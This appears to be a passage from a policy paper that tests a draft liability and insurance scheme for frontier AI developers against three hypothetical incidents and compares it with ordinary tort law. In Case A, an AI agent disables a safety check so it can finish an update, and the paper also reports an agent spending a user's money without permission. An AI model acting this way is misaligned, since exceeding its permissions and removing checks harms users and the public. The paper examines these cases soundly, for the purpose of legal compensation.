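An AI accident also would not reliably cause the developer a loss comparable to a nuclear operator's loss of its plant. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster ends both firms' profits, which might happen if the public turned against AI or the government banned the model. But a developer could instead keep most of its customers after harming other people. Trout adds that a start-up may worry more about running out of money than about a rare disaster, so even the threat of losing the whole company deters it less.

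An insurer could take over some of the regulator's work if the law required developers to carry insurance and the insurer could refuse to provide it. A legislature could also offer the cap only to developers that let government inspectors examine their unreleased models and that adopt the precautions the inspectors require. A developer that refused would face unlimited liability, which would worry a company with $300 billion of assets but mean little to a start-up with $1 billion. The law would therefore need to make the same requirements a condition of operating for start-ups.

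Inspectors can require only the precautions they know about. If they knew about the first one in the table but not the other two, a developer with a $40 billion cap would buy the first and have no financial reason to look for the others.

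## Three hypothetical AI incidents under a draft scheme

Suppose Congress applied the following scheme to five frontier developers. The figures are illustrations, not recommendations.

- **Trigger:** The scheme applies once a single incident involving a frontier model causes at least $1 billion of damage to outsiders. Smaller incidents stay under ordinary law.
- **Liability:** The model's developer is strictly liable, and victims cannot sue anyone else. Lost income counts as damage even if nothing was physically harmed. The developer can recover money from anyone who meant to cause the harm.
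- **Payment:** Four layers divide the loss, as the table shows.

| Part of the loss | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $2 billion | The responsible developer's insurer |
| $2 billion to $42 billion | All five developers equally, up to $8 billion each |
| $42 billion to $200 billion | The government |
| Above $200 billion | Nobody, because of the liability cap |

### Case A: an agent causes a $12 billion outage

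A cloud company lets an AI agent install a security update overnight. To finish on time, the agent switches off a check that would have caught a fault in the update, which then takes the company's servers down for three days. Airlines, shops and hospitals lose $12 billion.

The insurer and the five developers each pay $2 billion. Victims have to prove that the agent caused the outage and how much they lost. The developer could still argue that some victims were slow to recover. The U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability* preserves this defense even after the worst nuclear accidents.

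The insurer could start paying within weeks, but the developers' money might take longer. Nuclear retrospective premiums are limited each year to about 16 percent of the maximum. If the scheme copied that limit, each developer would pay at most $1.25 billion a year, so Case A would take two annual payments.

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 shows what ordinary law might offer instead. A faulty update from the security company crashed Windows computers around the world. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights and said it had lost $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyer put the company's liability at less than $10 million, according to Fortune's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024), and later cited a limit in the two companies' contract.

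In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass against CrowdStrike, as CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports. She rejected Delta's arguments against the economic loss rule, which Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* describes as barring tort claims for losses that a contract governs.

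Stranded passengers who sued CrowdStrike for the cost of new flights, hotels and missed work did worse. A federal court dismissed their case in June 2025 because federal airline law overrode their claims (Bloomberg Tax, *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage*, 2025). They lost their appeal to the Fifth Circuit in *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2026), and in June 2026 they asked the full court to rehear the case (Chiem, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*, 2026).

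The victims in Case A could sue the cloud company, but its contracts would probably limit what customers could recover. They have no contract with the developer, and negligence law generally imposes no duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss, as Ramakrishnan (2026) explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. He wants courts to recognize such a duty when an AI agent does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. Switching off a safety check without permission might qualify.

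Victims would also have to show who was careless. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) points out that an agent may take a harmful path that the user did not fully choose and the developer did not specifically foresee.

If victims recovered the share that CrowdStrike's lawyer was willing to consider, they would get less than $240 million of their $12 billion. This is a pessimistic estimate, because Delta may still win more. The victims' own insurers might not pay quickly either. Two years after the CrowdStrike outage, United Airlines' cyber insurer asked a court to rule that it owed nothing, arguing that United was trying to recover the same losses twice (Romero, 2026, *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*).

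The scheme is far more generous to victims, but only if total losses pass a threshold. At $4 billion a day, a five-hour outage would cost victims about $830 million and leave them with only ordinary law, while a seven-hour outage would cost them about $1.2 billion, all of which they could claim under the scheme.

### Case B: criminals cause $90 billion of harm

One of the five developers releases an open-weight model. Criminals remove its safeguards and use it to sabotage power equipment in several states, causing $90 billion in injuries, property damage and lost business.

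The insurer pays $2 billion, the developers pay $40 billion, and the government pays the remaining $48 billion. If one developer cannot pay its $8 billion, the government's bill rises to $56 billion. Under the nuclear limit on yearly payments, the developers would pay their share in seven annual payments, so the government would also have to advance most of that money.

Under ordinary law, victims could sue the criminals, who could not pay, or the developer. Most would have suffered injury or property damage, which negligence law covers, but to win against the developer they would have to prove that publishing the model was careless and that the criminals needed it. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that current law requires plaintiffs to identify an established precaution that would have prevented the harm. For a model whose safeguards anyone can remove, the only effective precaution may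 have been not to publish it. Ramakrishnan doubts that product liability covers a free release with no commercial motive, so it might not help either.

If the developer had $30 billion in assets, victims who won every claim would recover only a third of their losses, after years of litigation and probably a bankruptcy.

The scheme also helps the developer, which pays $8 billion instead of losing all $30 billion. Its four rivals pay the same amount, although they had no part in the decision to publish. A developer with $150 billion of assets would gain even more, because it could owe the full $90 billion under ordinary law.

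Ramakrishnan objects more broadly to strict liability for misuse. A model might teach a beginner to code well enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet, or help a criminal send malicious emails faster. Ramakrishnan thinks it implausible that the developer should pay in either case, and expects that a developer facing such claims would make its models refuse harmless requests.

The $1 billion trigger excludes most of these cases, but it would include a huge fraud in which the model wrote only routine emails. A statute could avoid this by covering misuse only when it depends on an unusually dangerous ability, such as designing a new pathogen or finding and exploiting unknown software flaws.

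### Case C: a flaw causes $30 billion of small losses

A bookkeeping company builds its software on a frontier model that repeatedly makes the same tax error. Over two years, a million small businesses lose $30,000 each. In a similar but smaller real incident, OpenAI's experimental agent Operator reportedly spent a user's money without permission, and ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) warns that the same failure might have allowed much larger purchases.

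What the scheme pays depends on how a court counts the incidents.

| How the court counts | Insurers pay | Developers pay | Victims receive from the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| One incident | $2 billion | $28 billion, or $5.6 billion each | $30 billion |
| 24 monthly incidents of $1.25 billion | $30 billion, if the $2 billion limit applies afresh each month | Nothing | $30 billion |
| A million incidents of $30,000 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

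Insurers would argue that there was either one incident or a million, while developers would be happy with 24 or a million. Only the victims would have no reason to care whether the number of incidents was one or 24.

One insurance dispute shows how much a policy's wording matters. The British bank Lloyds TSB paid £125 million on 22,000 claims that it had sold people unsuitable pensions. Its policy covered only losses above £1 million. The insurers refused to reimburse the bank because the largest claim was only £35,000, according to Mondaq's *Counting claims after Lloyds TSB*. The bank therefore needed to combine the claims, and Devereux Chambers' *Aggregation of insurance claims* shows that the case depended on whether they formed a related series under the policy. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for the insurers in 2003.

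After the September 11 attacks, the World Trade Center's leaseholder argued that two planes meant two events, each with a $3.55 billion limit. Although the attacks had been televised, the dispute took five years to resolve. In 2006 a federal appeals court upheld verdicts that the attacks were one event for some insurers and two for nine others, because their policies were worded differently, Claims Journal reported. The leaseholder became entitled to about $4.6 billion.

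Under ordinary law, each small business in Case C could try to sue the bookkeeping company or the developer. Few would pay an expert to examine a frontier model over a $30,000 loss, and the loss would be harder to recover because it is purely financial. A class action would be more practical, but contract terms could still limit the payment. A regulator might help them more. The Lloyds TSB claims, for example, followed a compulsory review that regulators introduced, according to CMS's *House of Lords overturn Court of Appeal decision on aggregation*.

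If the scheme applied, each business would need only its accounts, a corrected tax calculation and proof that it had used the software. The combined losses would pass $1 billion within the first month, but no single business could know that.

### Changing one choice at a time

The next table shows the most that victims could receive under each version of the scheme. It assumes that the cloud company in Case A can pay $3 billion, the developer in Case B has $30 billion and the bookkeeping company in Case C can pay $1 billion. Case C counts as one incident.

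| Version | Case A: $12 billion | Case B: $90 billion | Case C: $30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft scheme | $12 billion | $90 billion | $30 billion |
| No cap | $12 billion | $90 billion | $30 billion |
| Deployer liable | $3 billion | Almost nothing | $1 billion |
| Certification required, developer uncertified | Ordinary law | $30 billion, under ordinary law | Ordinary law |
| No government layer | $12 billion | $64 billion | $30 billion |

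Removing the $200 billion cap changes nothing in these cases, because none of them reaches it. In a $250 billion disaster, removing the cap would let victims pursue the developer for the last $50 billion. The developer in Case B would have only $22 billion left after paying into the pool, while one of the largest technology companies might be able to pay in full. The change would therefore help victims of the worst disasters at the expense of the richest developers' shareholders. In disasters below the cap, the $8 billion limit on each developer's payment matters more.

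If the deployer is liable instead, developers pay less, but most victims receive less compensation because the insurance and the pool cover only developers. In Case B, the deployers are the criminals, so the victims have nobody worth suing. One advantage is that the cloud company in Case A would have a strong reason to make someone approve the agent's updates.

Certification could help prevent all three incidents, though an auditor would be more likely to notice a repeated tax error than to predict what an agent might do one night. Ramakrishnan adds that fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new dangers, and certification could require them to look. But if the scheme covered only certified developers, victims of an uncertified developer would suffer for its choice not to be certified. It would be fairer to pay them anyway and recover the money from the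 developer. Careful developers would gain from that rule. Open-weight developers would lose if certifiers required developers to be able to withdraw their models.

Without the government layer, the developer in Case B owes the last $48 billion but has only $22 billion left. Taxpayers save $48 billion unless Congress later decides to help. Congress might also lower the cap to $42 billion, since the nuclear cap is set at the top of the industry pool. Victims would then receive 47 percent of their losses, and under nuclear rules only $6.3 billion could be paid out before a court approved more. The government would also lose the chance, noted in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, to ask for something in return for its commitment.

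### What a drafter should check

1. **Can people with purely financial losses claim?** The passengers stranded by CrowdStrike could not. The statute should create a federal right to compensation, because state claims may fail when they conflict with other federal laws.
2. **What happens just below the trigger?** In Case A, two more hours of outage turn a weak lawsuit into full compensation. A much lower trigger would leave fewer victims on the wrong side of it.
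3. **Does the responsible developer pay more than its rivals?** In Cases A and B it doesn't. It could pay a larger first share, in proportion to its assets, before the others owe anything.
4. **Can every developer pay?** One default in Case B costs taxpayers $8 billion. Reactor owners must show every year that they have guaranteed their retrospective premiums, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014). If the nuclear regulator has to cover a missing payment, it can also make the owner agree to lose its license automatically. AI developers have no such license, so they should post collateral.
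5. **Who provides money while the developers pay in installments?** Victims in Case B could otherwise wait seven years. The U.S. Code allows emergency payments after a nuclear accident without making victims give up their other claims, and an AI statute could do the same.
6. **How much must the model contribute to a crime?** Without a limit, routine emails could bring a fraud into the scheme. With too strict a test, the victims in Case B would have to prove that no other model could have helped the criminals.
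7. **Do the statute, the insurance policies and the pool agreement define an incident in the same way?** Different wording split the World Trade Center insurers. For Case C, the definition should combine losses from the same flaw even when they occur months apart or the developer has updated the model in between.
8. **Who can ask a court to apply the scheme?** A small business in Case C sees only its own $30,000 loss. Nuclear law lets any "interested person" ask a court to find that claims may exceed the cap. An AI statute could give victims, insurers and regulators a similar right, and require developers to report repeated errors.
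9. **Can victims' insurers claim too?** If they had already paid $4 billion of the losses in Case A and could not recover it, each developer would owe $1.2 billion instead of $2 billion. The statute should settle this, and prevent victims from collecting twice, before anyone sets a premium.
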